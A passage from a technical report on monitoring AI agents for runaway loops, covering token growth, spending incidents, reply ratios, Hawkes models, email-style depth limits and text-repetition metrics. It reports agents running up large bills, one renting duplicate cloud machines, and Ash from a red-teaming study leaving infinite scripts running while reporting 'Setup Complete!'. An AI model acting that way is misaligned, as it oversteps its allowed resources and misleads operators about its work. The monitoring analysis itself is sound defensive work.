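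Token use in the supervisor's workflow is noisy. The largest round used 7.5 times as many tokens as the smallest, so a criterion based on a single ratio could easily trigger on one unusual round. A criterion that requires ten successive increases of more than 25 per cent could not trigger on these rounds in any order, because ten such increases would multiply the starting value by at least 9.3.

Two successive increases of 25 per cent would multiply the tokens used per round by 1.56. The three equal agents cannot have had even two such increases, because their highest round used only 1.44 times as many tokens as their lowest. Yet they went 50 rounds without agreeing on anything. Their total rose almost in a straight line, by about 6,089 tokens per round, so a limit on the total would eventually stop them.

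Counting tokens per second instead of per round changes the comparison again. Dividing the totals by the running times gives 227 tokens per second for the single agent, 280 for the supervisor's workflow and 266 for the three equals. The rates are similar probably because everything ran on one graphics card, whose speed limits the rate whatever the agents do. The card's memory use also stayed between 28.7 and 28.9 per cent, even as the supervisor's workflow approached its total of 866,520 tokens, so someone monitoring the machine would have seen it busy but working normally.

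Xing and colleagues also ran each workflow three more times with different random seeds. The averages were 1,442,675, 921,548 and 299,931 tokens, and each standard deviation was below 9 per cent of its average. The totals are therefore fairly reproducible for this model and task. Another model would give other totals, but the shapes should change less, because they depend mainly on how much earlier text a workflow carries into the next round.

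### More than 15,000 calls for one ledger entry

Reports of real incidents seldom include a curve. One of the best known comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) brought it to a wider audience, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in more detail.

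A global financial-services provider used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (an entry marked as empty), and its tool for formatting the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up charges of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

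That is more than 250 calls a minute at about $3.30 each. Steinberger's agents, which were doing ordinary software work, are a useful comparison.

| | Accounting agent | Steinberger's 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | over 250 | 176 |
| Calls per minute and agent | over 250 | 1.8 |
| Cost per call | about $3.30 | $0.17 |
| Spending per hour | about $50,000 | about $1,800 |

Total calls per minute differ little between the two cases, but the number per agent differs by a factor of about 140, and spending per hour by a factor of about 28.

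The cost of $3.30 per call is oddly high. At Steinberger's average price of $2.16 per million tokens, it would buy about 1.5 million tokens, more than even a one-million-token context window can hold. So the accounting agent either used a much more expensive model or called paid services that were not language models. Churchill describes them only as high-cost API calls (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). If the agent was calling other paid services, a token count would have missed much of the bill.

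It is also unclear whether a growth criterion would have helped, because the published figures are totals. If the agent reached 250 calls a minute straight away and stayed there, the growth ratio with a five-minute delay would be high for the first five minutes and 1 for the rest of the hour, so a formula with a ten-minute window would never be true. Such a run is abnormal in its level, specifically the number of calls for a single ledger entry. At that pace, the agent would have passed 1,000 calls and spent about $3,300 after four minutes. A bill that arrives a day later is too late to help stop a loop that lasts less than an hour.

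Churchill's remedy is a ceiling that the software checks before every paid call. It would have limited the charges whatever the shape of the curve, without needing to detect growth. It would not have undone the damage to the transactions, which none of the three counts measures.

### A bill for rented machines

In May 2026, an agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent a deadline and full access to an Amazon cloud account. Lan Tian, a member of the network, described the episode, from the agent's first request to the operator's bill of $6,531.30, in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

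According to InfoQ's summary, the agent decided that it needed five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied the template for this setup several times, creating another copy each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when the charge reached their card. Members of the network estimated that a rented server for $5 a month could have done the job.

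A token count would show almost nothing here, as in the earlier example of two agents that start a server every minute. Applying a template takes one short tool call, and the machines then cost money by the hour whether or not the agent generates more tokens. If an agent adds a copy at regular intervals, the total cost rises quadratically. If the agent then stops completely, spending continues at its latest rate, but someone monitoring only tokens would conclude that the loop had ended.

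The log of actions is the better source for purchases. InfoQ recommends alerts on calls that start large machines. A monitor could also multiply the number of running machines by their hourly prices to get the current spending rate long before the bill arrives. It would need the prices of everything the agent can rent.

The loop may not have caused the entire $6,531 bill, because Lan Tian's account describes efforts to waste the agent's outgoing traffic, which cloud companies charge for. Amazon also later reduced the charge to $1,894. The same run therefore has two spending figures that differ by a factor of 3.4, and neither was available while the agent was working.

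### Adoption can look like a runaway

A criterion also must not flag normal activity, and exponential growth in token use is now quite ordinary. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. The analysis valued that use at API prices, regardless of who pays, and used breakpoint fits, which split a curve into stretches and estimate a separate growth rate for each.

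The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of daily spending for the median OpenAI researcher. Spending stayed near zero through February 2026, reached about $50 by April and $150 by June, levelled off into July, and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

With a delay of one month and g = 0.25, the growth formula would be false on the plateau and true during the climb in August. Dividing by the number of researchers would not help, because the chart already shows one typical researcher's spending. Some of the money may well have gone into useless loops, but a curve at this level can't show whether it did.

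Token use can also grow quickly across whole markets. He et al. report that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion a week in March 2026. That is a doubling about every two and a half months, or an average increase of 32 per cent a month, which would also exceed a threshold of 25 per cent a month.

Adoption does grow more slowly than most dangerous loops. Use that doubles every month grows by 2.3 per cent a day, or about 0.1 per cent an hour, so with g = 0.25 the formula can be true for it only if the delay is longer than about ten days. A delay of one hour therefore excludes such growth, but it also excludes any loop that grows by less than 25 per cent an hour, and a loop that grows by 20 per cent an hour is 79 times as large after a day. Using several delays in parallel, such as five minutes, an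 hour and six hours, would cover more of this range, though the formula will also be true of the morning rush at the longer delays.

### Counting per task

The other way to keep adoption from affecting the criterion is to count per task. If twice as many people use an agent for the same kind of work, total tokens double but tokens per task stay the same. In the accounting case, one ledger entry led to more than 15,000 calls, which would stand out however many agents a company runs.

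Xing and colleagues also ran versions of their workflows in which the agents could accept a satisfactory result. These finished within two rounds on average and used 2,079 tokens for the single agent, 8,217 for the supervisor's workflow and 3,233 for the three equals. If the limit per task were ten times these amounts, the endless version of each workflow would exceed it by round 15 at the latest for the single agent, between rounds 2 and 9 for the supervisor's workflow, and between rounds 5 and 7 for the three equals. The limit would stop all three long before round 50, including the two that a sustained growth criterion could never detect.

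But the versions that finished had a more lenient standard for success, and a hard task with a strict standard can take far more than ten times the usual effort. In the *TokTier* measurements, one user turn in a hundred needed around 20 times the median number of calls or more. A tenfold limit would interrupt those turns, which may include the most valuable work.

Counting per task also requires every call to carry a label for its task, including calls by sub-agents and background processes. The count misses calls without a label. It also misses loops that spread over many tasks, because each task they create adds to the denominator. Giving new tasks the original request's label solves this within one system, but not when an agent emails another company's agent, whose reply arrives as a new request.

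Shared costs are harder to assign. A rented machine may serve several tasks or, as with the duplicates in the DN42 case, none. InfoQ suggests giving each agent workload its own cloud account, so that everything the workload rents can be attributed to it. It also mentions looking for anomalies in the charges for a single service, such as Amazon's model service, instead of in the account total. An alarm on model charges would have shortened the wait in the stolen-keys case, but it would have missed the machines that the DN42 agent rented.

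### Comparing with a baseline

Normal usage differs between workloads, so a single company-wide threshold will be too strict for some and too loose for others. A monitor can instead divide each value by a baseline for the same workload, such as its average over the past 30 days. A research agent that usually makes 80 calls and a billing agent that usually makes four can then share one threshold, such as twice the baseline.

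A moving baseline adjusts well to growing adoption. If use doubles every month, the average of the past 30 days rises with it, and the ratio of current use to that average settles at 1.39, even after a year, when use has grown about 4,000-fold. But a loop that starts from the usual level and doubles its use every hour passes twice the baseline after about one hour.

What this gives up is slow growth. For a smooth exponential curve with doubling time D and a baseline that averages the past W days, the ratio settles at

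u / (1 − e^(−u)), where u = W × ln 2 / D

With a baseline window of W = 30 days, the ratio reaches 2 only if the doubling time D is shorter than about 13 days. A loop that doubles more slowly never triggers the alarm, no matter how large it becomes. A loop that runs at a constant rate raises the baseline to its own level and counts as normal after 30 days, so the alarm can miss a slow, cheap loop entirely. A fixed baseline from a period that someone has checked avoids both problems, but ordinary adoption then sets off the alarm again unless the count is per task.

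New models also make a baseline less reliable. If Willison's guess is right, spending per researcher rose 3.6-fold within weeks because a better model came out. Tokens per task may have risen too, since people tend to give a more capable agent longer tasks. Somebody then has to decide whether to reset the baseline, and for a few weeks there is little history to base that decision on.

Splitting the data into finer workloads makes this shortage permanent. A company with 1,000 agent runs a month and 50 kinds of task has about 20 runs of each kind. That is enough to estimate a rough median, but 20 runs give very little evidence of how much the hardest one per cent of healthy runs can cost, and the threshold has to be above that cost.

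## Message rates and reply ratios

Messages between agents are as easy to count as tokens, but their rate depends on both how often someone outside prompts the agents and how many further messages the agents then send each other. Only the second can make a loop run away, so a jump in messages per minute doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are stuck in conversation.

Suppose people send one group of agents 10 messages a minute, and each leads to one more, for a total of 20 messages a minute. Another group gets only 2 messages a minute from people, but each leads to nine more, so its total is also 20. The groups look identical on a chart of messages per minute, although the second is much closer to running away.

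The reply ratio, n, is the average number of messages that one message directly triggers. Mathematicians call it the branching ratio because each message can branch into several replies, which can branch again.

### The size of a cascade

If one message triggers n replies on average, those replies trigger n² messages, which trigger n³, and so on. The expected size of the whole cascade, including the first message, is

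1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. A reply ratio of 0.5 gives an average of 2 messages, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. The total message rate is the outside rate multiplied by the same factor, which explains the two groups above. The first has n = 0.5 and the second n = 0.9. If both ratios rise by 0.08, the first group's traffic goes from 20 to about 24 messages a minute and the second's from 20 to 100.

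At n = 1, the sum is infinite. Above 1, each generation of replies is, on average, larger than the last. With n = 1.2, one message leads to about 6 messages in the tenth generation and 38 in the twentieth.

These are averages, and single cascades vary a lot. If the number of replies to a message follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, then at n = 0.9 more than half of cascades contain only one or two messages, and a few very long ones raise the average to 10. Even at n = 1.2, about 69 per cent of cascades die out. A developer who sees one conversation between two agents end has therefore learned very little about n.

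The growth template from the first section divides a state variable by its earlier value. The reply ratio doesn't need this step, because it is already the growth factor from one generation of messages to the next. The criterion can compare it directly with a threshold c close to 1:

G[0,T] ( n(t) > c )

Here n(t) is the reply ratio estimated from recent messages. If a change to the agents' instructions raises n from 0.6 to 0.9, the robustness value rises by 0.3, even though no loop has run away yet.

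The ratio alone doesn't determine how fast traffic grows. At n = 1.2, traffic doubles roughly every four generations, which is about two minutes if each reply takes 30 seconds and about two hours if each takes 30 minutes. So the delay between replies also matters for deciding how quickly someone has to react.

A ratio close to 1 is also not a fault in itself. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, analysed more than a year of data from the CME exchange and found that packets arrive in clusters that trigger further activity at a nearly critical level (just below n = 1). The measurements also show that two streams with equal message rates can put very different loads on the software that receives them. For a simulated receiver that needs 32 microseconds per packet, the 99th-percentile delay was four to five times that processing time with the real arrival times, but small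 when the same number of packets arrived at independent random times.

### Several agents

When agents differ in how readily they answer, one number is not enough. A matrix can hold a separate ratio for each pair of sender and responder. Suppose a message from agent A triggers 1.2 messages from agent B on average, and a message from B triggers 0.9 from A:

| | triggers from A | triggers from B |
|---|---|---|
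| Message from A | 0 | 1.2 |
| Message from B | 0.9 | 0 |

Every 100 messages from A lead to 120 from B, which lead to 108 from A. The traffic therefore grows by 8 per cent per round trip, even though each message from B brings back fewer than one on average. Per generation, it grows by a factor of √1.08, or about 1.04. This factor is the spectral radius of the matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Here the eigenvalues solve λ² = 1.2 × 0.9, so they are about 1.04 and −1.04.

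When there are several agents, the spectral radius, ρ, replaces n. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) gives ρ < 1 as a necessary and sufficient condition for stability. Averaging the ratios does not work. If A's messages trigger 1.9 replies each and B's trigger 0.5, the average is 1.2, but 100 messages from A lead to only 95 from A in the next round. The spectral radius is 0.97, so the conversation dies out.

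The spectral radius, ρ, also depends on the number of agents. In a shared channel where each agent answers any other agent's message with a probability of 30 per cent, ρ is 0.3 times the number of other agents. With four agents, ρ is 0.9 and a cascade averages 10 messages. Adding a fifth raises ρ to 1.2, and the channel can run away even though the first four behave as before.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same mathematics to harm that spreads through a fleet of agents, for example when an attack that works on one agent reaches others through a shared tool. Each entry of its matrix is the expected number of harmful events that a single event at one agent directly triggers at another. The model also includes shocks that hit all agents at once, such as compromised software they all depend on. Separating triggered events from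 shared shocks is useful for messages too. After an outage, twenty agents may each send an error report within a few seconds without having read each other's messages, and a monitor that treats these reports as replies will greatly overestimate the reply ratio.

### Separating prompts from replies

A Hawkes process is a model of events that make further events more likely for a while. Ross and Deutsch (2026), in *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data*, write the expected rate of messages from participant m at time t as

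λₘ(t) = μₘ(t) + Σ K(dᵢ→m) · g(t − tᵢ)

The sum runs over all earlier messages. Message i came from participant dᵢ at time tᵢ. The matrix entry K(dᵢ→m) from above is the average number of messages from m that one message from dᵢ triggers. The function g spreads these replies over time and has a total area of 1, so K remains a count. A common choice is g(z) = βe^(−βz), which gives an average delay of 1/β.

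The background rate, μ, is the rate at which an agent sends messages that no earlier message triggered. Suppose an agent has a background rate of 0.2 messages a minute, a K of 0.9 for messages from its partner, and an average reply delay of 2 minutes. A message that the partner sent 2 minutes ago adds 0.9 × 0.5 × e^(−1), or about 0.17, to the agent's current rate, bringing it to about 0.37 messages a minute. This contribution shrinks as the message gets older.

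A morning rush raises μ but not K, which rises when agents begin to answer each other more readily. Software can estimate μ and K from a log, and so distinguish organic load from total load as described in the section on measurement.

The basic model assumes that every message from the same sender has the same effect. Ross and Deutsch doubted this and fitted a refined version to a private group chat of nine people, using only the sender and time of each message over one year. Participant 7 sent an average of 0.27 messages in response when participant 3 opened a new conversation, but only 0.11 when participant 3's message was itself a reply. The refined model has one matrix for opening messages and another, L, for replies. Only L determines whether the process is stable, because a cascade has a single opening message and any endless chain must consist of replies to replies.

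The gap can be far larger among agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. Posts received an average of 7.7 direct replies, and the median wait for the first was 24 seconds. But comments received an average of only 0.07 replies, and the deepest thread had five levels.

Stability depends on the ratio for replies, which is 0.07, so Moltbook was nowhere near a runaway, however fast its agents answered. With these two ratios, an average thread has 1 + 7.7/(1 − 0.07), or about 9.3 messages, of which 8.3 are replies. Dividing replies by messages gives an overall ratio of 0.89, which is misleadingly close to the threshold. A monitor should therefore calculate the ratio for replies separately from the ratio for opening messages.

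### Two agents told to keep answering each other

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to provoke failures in a small group of agents. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with email, file access and Discord accounts. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, had the same owner.

The looping study began with a false alarm. Agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. If the person wrote one message in four, for example, each prompt led to a cascade of four messages, including the prompt, and the reply ratio was 0.75. The conversation would have died out once the person stopped. Counting people's messages separately from agents' messages shows this, while a chart of messages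 per minute doesn't.

The researchers then made four increasingly ambitious attempts to produce a real loop. In each, someone other than the owner gave the instructions on Discord.

In the first attempt, Ash was to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing changed. It found one, checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and declared the file system stable.

The second request, designed as a trap, was for Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file, so that each check would change the file. Ash avoided an endless conversation by starting two background scripts, one to monitor the file and one to update it, and then reported "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were infinite loops. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly said that the setup would waste resources and create processes that would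 be hard to stop later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the copy. This belongs on the diagonal of the matrix, where an agent's messages trigger more messages from the same agent. Ash identified the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the exchange.

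The fourth attempt worked when the researcher told both agents to act as relays, answering every message from the other with a comment and a further question. Shapira and colleagues report that the exchange went on for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

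Over nine days, or 12,960 minutes, the relay used fewer than 5 tokens a minute. The paper doesn't break the total down. If it covers only the text of the messages, at an assumed 200 tokens each, the agents exchanged about 300 messages, or one every 43 minutes. If it includes text that the models reread, they exchanged fewer messages. No sensible limit on messages or tokens per minute would stop such a conversation. A growth criterion wouldn't detect it either, because one reply per message at a steady pace keeps the rate flat.

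Of these numbers, only the reply ratio looks unusual. The instructions call for exactly one answer to every message, which practically fixes the ratio at 1. A threshold of c = 1 would narrowly miss this case, so the criterion needs a slightly lower one, such as 0.95. A useful long collaboration can also have a ratio near 1, and Ash and Flux did produce something. The ratio doesn't measure what their messages meant, so it can't show whether the later ones still added anything.

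The duration is in some doubt. *AI Infrastructure Safety*, a third-party catalogue of agent failures, puts the relay at about one hour, after which both agents ended their own scheduled jobs. By that account it was not a runaway loop, because it stopped by itself. Bau Lab's *Suggestions*, kept by the research group, collects proposed corrections to the paper based on a comparison with the original logs, so the first-hand figure of nine days may not be final. If the same 60,000 tokens were sent in one hour, the rate would have been 1,000 tokens a minute, over 200 times the nine-day rate. The reply ratio while the relay ran would be about 1 in either case.

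The two scripts that Ash and Flux set up in the second attempt send no messages, so they would not appear in the ratio. Flux's scheduled job is harder to classify, because any message Flux sends after a scheduled wake-up looks like the start of a new conversation. A Hawkes model would count that message in the background rate, although the loop created the job. To avoid this, the software has to record which message led to each scheduled job and treat later wake-ups as replies to that message.

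### Agents that answer too readily

Ash and Flux were following instructions, so their case shows little about how often agents reply when nobody tells them to. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people using two collections of real email, one with 149 accounts at the energy company Enron and one with 1,104 from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Agents given the histories of these accounts were activated every three hours and could reply, start a new conversation or do nothing.

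Left to themselves, the agents gradually stopped sending messages because they did not start enough new conversations. Miao and colleagues then let 10 per cent of the accounts send their real historical messages at the original times. This kept the network active, but the other agents wrote too much. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness inclines models to answer.

Both results fit a reply ratio that is higher than people's but still below 1. This is an inference from the message volumes, since messages would probably not stop at a ratio of 1 or more. It suggests that ordinary email between agents produces many messages but not runaway growth, at least with these models and instructions. The ratio may still be close to 1, though, and a total message count would not show that.

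Part of the excess came from the schedule. An agent that wakes every three hours gets eight chances a day to answer something. When each agent's wake times came from a Hawkes process based on the weekly rhythm and the agent's own recent activity, the simulated network matched the real one much better. The error in reciprocity, the share of connections in which both sides write to each other, fell from 0.31 to 0.11, and the error in the weekend drop in traffic fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The reply ratio therefore depends on the whole system, including the scheduler, and an operator may be able to lower it without changing the model.

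### Estimating the ratio

If each message records which earlier message it answers, the ratio can be estimated by counting, but a short window biases the estimate downward. Suppose agents receive 100 messages from outside, send 120 replies, and then send 144 replies to those. The true ratio is 1.2, but the log contains 264 replies among 364 messages, which gives 0.73, because no agent has had time to answer the latest 144. Calculated this way, the ratio can never reach 1, even during a runaway loop. Dividing the replies by only the 220 messages old enough to have been answered gives the correct 1.2.

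A single conversation is a poor basis for the reply ratio. In a simple exchange of ten messages, nine trigger a reply, so the ratio is 0.9. While the exchange is still running, however, every message old enough to have an answer has exactly one, so the ratio is 1. An alarm therefore needs to average over many conversations or require a long minimum duration.

Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether n is above or below 1 when it is near that threshold. If replies are Poisson-distributed, the standard error of n is roughly the square root of n/N, where N is the number of messages. After 100 messages, an estimate of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could easily be above 1. It takes about 1,500 messages for an estimate of 0.95 to be two standard errors below 1, or about six weeks at the pace assumed for Ash and Flux.

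The ratio can also change within the window. If it is 0.8 for 200 messages and then rises to 1.3 for the next 50, the average is 0.9 and the system still meets the criterion for stability. A shorter window would reflect the rise sooner, but with a larger random error. Changes in outside prompting can make the ratio look too high. If a model has a constant background rate, a morning rush of outside prompts will be counted as agents triggering each other. Ross and Deutsch avoid this by letting the background rate vary with the hour, weekday and month.

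Many logs contain no reply links, so the software has to infer them from timing. The Hawkes model treats the trigger of each message as unknown. Ross and Deutsch ran 20,000 rounds of random sampling over the possible links and parameter values, and discarded the first 5,000. Inferring links from timing works better for human chats, where a quick answer probably belongs to the latest message, than for agents on a schedule. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check for anything that needs attention, so any message from the past half hour may have triggered the agent's next message.

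Saving only the number of messages per interval makes a Hawkes model harder to fit. Lambe, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process*, explain that the standard fitting method fails because nobody can calculate the probability of the observed counts directly, and that several existing workarounds are biased. Their alternative is a neural network, trained on simulated data, that estimates the parameters with accuracy close to that of much slower methods. But their model restricts the branching ratio to values below 1, as is usual for processes known to be stable, so a monitor with this restriction could never report a runaway loop. Storing each message's exact time and reply link takes less work and avoids both problems.

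*HawkesLLM* (Deng, Ye and Xie, 2026) gives an example of how unstable an estimate can be. The system simulates how a news story spreads. A Hawkes process determines when the next article appears and which type of outlet publishes it, and a language model writes the text. Deng, Ye and Xie fitted the process to 248 real articles about NASA's Artemis II mission, sorted into five outlet types, and checked its spectral radius before using it.

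The best fit had a radius of 1.0535. Deng and colleagues rejected it as unstable and chose the best stable fit, which had a slower decay of influence and a radius of 0.8708. When they later refitted the model to only the first 198 articles, the decay rate from the rejected fit gave a radius of 0.8467, so the last 50 articles determined whether the model with that decay rate was stable. This isn't surprising, since the model has 25 triggering strengths and 5 background rates, and the full dataset has only about eight articles per parameter.

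Rejecting unstable fits makes sense for a simulator, which would otherwise produce endless articles, but a monitor needs those fits because its alarm is meant to detect a radius above 1. With so little data, estimating fewer numbers would be safer, for example a single ratio for all replies between agents.

### Counting depth

Email had runaway loops long before language models. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, describes the "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one incoming message causes a program to send several, and each of these triggers the same fault when it arrives. The document, known as RFC 3834, sets rules for automatic replies that would keep the reply ratio low:

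- A program should not automatically answer a message that is marked as automatic. This brings the ratio between two such programs down to 0.
- An out-of-office notice should not go to the same sender more than once in several days, with seven days as the default.
- An automatic response should generally have only one recipient, so that it cannot fan out.

Moore also recommends that each response name the message it answers, in header fields called In-Reply-To and References. Emails between agents can therefore record the reply links that otherwise have to be estimated with a Hawkes model. However, the ban on answering automatic messages is too strict for agents, because it would stop them from working together by email.

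Mail servers have a simpler defence against loops. Each server that passes a message on adds a "Received" line to the message's header, and a server can refuse a message that has too many of these lines. The standard *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008, RFC 5321) includes this count as a way to detect loops. Cisco's mail appliance, for instance, stops a message at 100 such lines.

The equivalent for agents would be reply depth, the number of steps between a message and the outside prompt that started the conversation. A draft that circulated at the IETF in the 1990s proposed a similar count that automatic replies would carry and increase, with the recipient responsible for stopping the loop. The Received count alone would not be enough, because each reply is a new message whose count starts again from zero.

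A depth limit of 50 would have caught the relay between Ash and Flux without estimating a ratio. At one message every 43 minutes, the conversation would have reached that depth after about a day and a half. Healthy conversations seldom get that far. The probability that a cascade reaches depth 50 is at most n⁵⁰, which is about 0.5 per cent for n = 0.9. For n = 0.99 this bound is 61 per cent, so systems with long, legitimate exchanges need a higher limit. In the false alarm, every message from the person would have reset the depth to zero, so the alarm would not have gone off.

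A depth limit alone does not keep the number of messages small when each message triggers more than one reply. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, calls hop counting "a weapon of last resort" and describes a user with three accounts who wants every message to reach all of them, and so sets each account to forward to the other two. Each message then produces two more, and with a limit of 50 hops the original sender receives 1,125,899,906,842,624 bounces. If each message produced only one more (a reply ratio of 1), the same limit would stop the loop after about 50 messages. A depth limit therefore needs a second limit on the total number of messages that can descend from one prompt.

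Bernstein's remedy for forwarding loops is to have each forwarding program record its address in a header line. A program that finds its own address there does not forward the message. Between agents, this rule would block every normal conversation, because the same two participants take many turns.

The depth count also works only if every program passes it on. Cisco lists removal of the Received line as a common cause of runaway mail loops, and an agent can accidentally drop the count when it copies a message's content into a new conversation. Moore's seven-day rule applies to repeats of the same response to the same sender. Repeats are easy to detect when a program sends a fixed text, but a language model can word the same answer differently every time.

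## Repetition and oscillation in text and actions

A language model can give the same answer in different words, so a monitor needs a rule for how similar two messages or actions must be to count as a repeat. A looser rule catches more rewordings but also flags more normal work.

### From identical calls to similar wording

The strictest rule uses a hash, a short code computed from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and different texts practically never share one by accident. To find repeated tool calls, the software hashes each call's tool name and arguments and checks whether an earlier call had the same hash. MD5, a common method, produces 16-byte hashes, so the hashes for a million calls take up 16 MB.

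One extra space changes the hash, so the software first puts each call into a standard form. *DeLoop*, for example, standardizes whitespace and the order of arguments. In *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, typed text must match exactly, but two clicks count as the same if they land close together. A hash doesn't show how close two clicks are, so the program has to compare their coordinates.

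Word overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is a looser measure. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance, d, which lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − d measures the similarity of the two texts.

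Suppose an agent searches for "cheap hotels in Oslo". The table compares that search with four possible next ones.

| Next search | Same hash | Word overlap | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap hotels in Oslo | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oslo hotels cheap | no | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| affordable accommodation in Oslo | no | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| cheap hotels in Bergen | no | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In the second row, the two searches share three of four words, which gives an overlap of 0.75. Turning one into the other takes 12 edits, and the longer search has 20 characters, so the edit similarity is 1 − 12/20, or 0.40.

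Of the three searches that differ from the original, only the Bergen search looks for something new, yet it has the highest edit similarity to the original. Any threshold on edit similarity or word overlap that is low enough to flag both rewordings would also flag the Bergen search. Embeddings, which compare meaning instead of wording, would probably place the rewordings closer to the original than the Bergen search, but they have other problems.

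### An alternation worked by hand

The choice of which two texts to compare matters as much as the measure. Lag-p similarity compares each text with the one p steps earlier:

sₚ(t) = 1 − d(a(t), a(t−p))

Here a(t) is the text produced at step t. Word overlap can replace 1 − d, as can a hash comparison that gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on. In one example, the small model Qwen2.5-7B alternates between "We begin with a prologue." (A) and "We start with a prologue." (B). Each sentence has 25 characters. "Begin" and "start" share no letters, so turning one into the other takes five substitutions, and d = 5/25 = 0.20.

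| Step | Text | Lag-1 similarity | Lag-2 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | – |
| 2 | B | 0.80 | – |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | B | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | A | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | B | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Comparing hashes would give only zeros in the lag-1 column and only ones in the lag-2 column. Word overlap at lag 1 would be 4/6, or 0.67. A monitor that compares each text only with the previous one would find no exact repeat, although the loop produced nothing new after step 2.

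An oscillation criterion for text therefore needs a high lag-2 similarity and a clearly lower lag-1 similarity, held for k periods of two steps each:

G[0,2k−1] ( s₂(t) ≥ h and s₂(t) − s₁(t) ≥ m )

Time is measured in steps, h is the lowest lag-2 similarity that counts as a return, and m is the smallest accepted gap between the two similarities. With h = 0.9, m = 0.1, k = 2 and a start at step 3, the lag-2 similarity exceeds h by 0.1 and the gap exceeds m by 0.1 at every step up to step 6, so the robustness value is 0.1.

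If the model wrote A at every step instead, both similarities would be 1 and the gap between them would be 0. The robustness value would be −0.1, because that loop is stuck rather than oscillating. A separate condition, s₁(t) ≥ h, covers stuck loops.

For a cycle of p steps, s₂ becomes sₚ, the window covers pk steps, and the similarity at every shorter lag must be lower. Without the last requirement, the A-B-A-B loop would also count as a four-step cycle.

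As with the growth formula, a single exception, such as an added apology, makes this formula false. Averaging the similarities over the run is less sensitive to such exceptions.

### Paraphrases that return every second round

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, used such an average. They had eight language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, with each model rewriting its own latest paraphrase for 15 rounds. Their score, the 2-periodicity degree, is

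τ = 1 − (1/(M−2)) · Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and the sum runs from i = 3 to M, so 15 rounds give 13 comparisons. A score of 1 means every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier.

For six of the models, τ ranged from 0.60 (Llama3-70B) to 0.86 (Qwen2.5-7B), so the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart was 0.14 to 0.40. Wang and colleagues give 0.68 as the distance between a text and its direct paraphrase. They also describe the cycle of Qwen2.5-72B as particularly strong.

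The score alone can't distinguish a cycle from a standstill, because a model that repeats one sentence also gets 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also plotted the distances between all pairs of rounds. Even-numbered rounds resembled one another, as did odd-numbered rounds, which is the pattern of a two-step cycle.

The cycle was hard to break. It persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when four models took turns. Replacing words with synonyms in 5 per cent of the text after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67.

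Other tasks led to similar cycles, with τ at 0.86 for polishing a text, 0.83 for clarifying it and 0.65 for making it more formal. Translating back and forth between two languages gave 0.87, which is less surprising because a faithful translator should return to something close to the original every second step.

In one variant, the model also received the previous paraphrase and had to produce something different from both texts. The cycle grew to three steps, so a monitor that only compares outputs two steps apart (lag 2) would miss it. Agents usually see much more of their history, so their cycles may be longer, or they may notice the repetition and stop.

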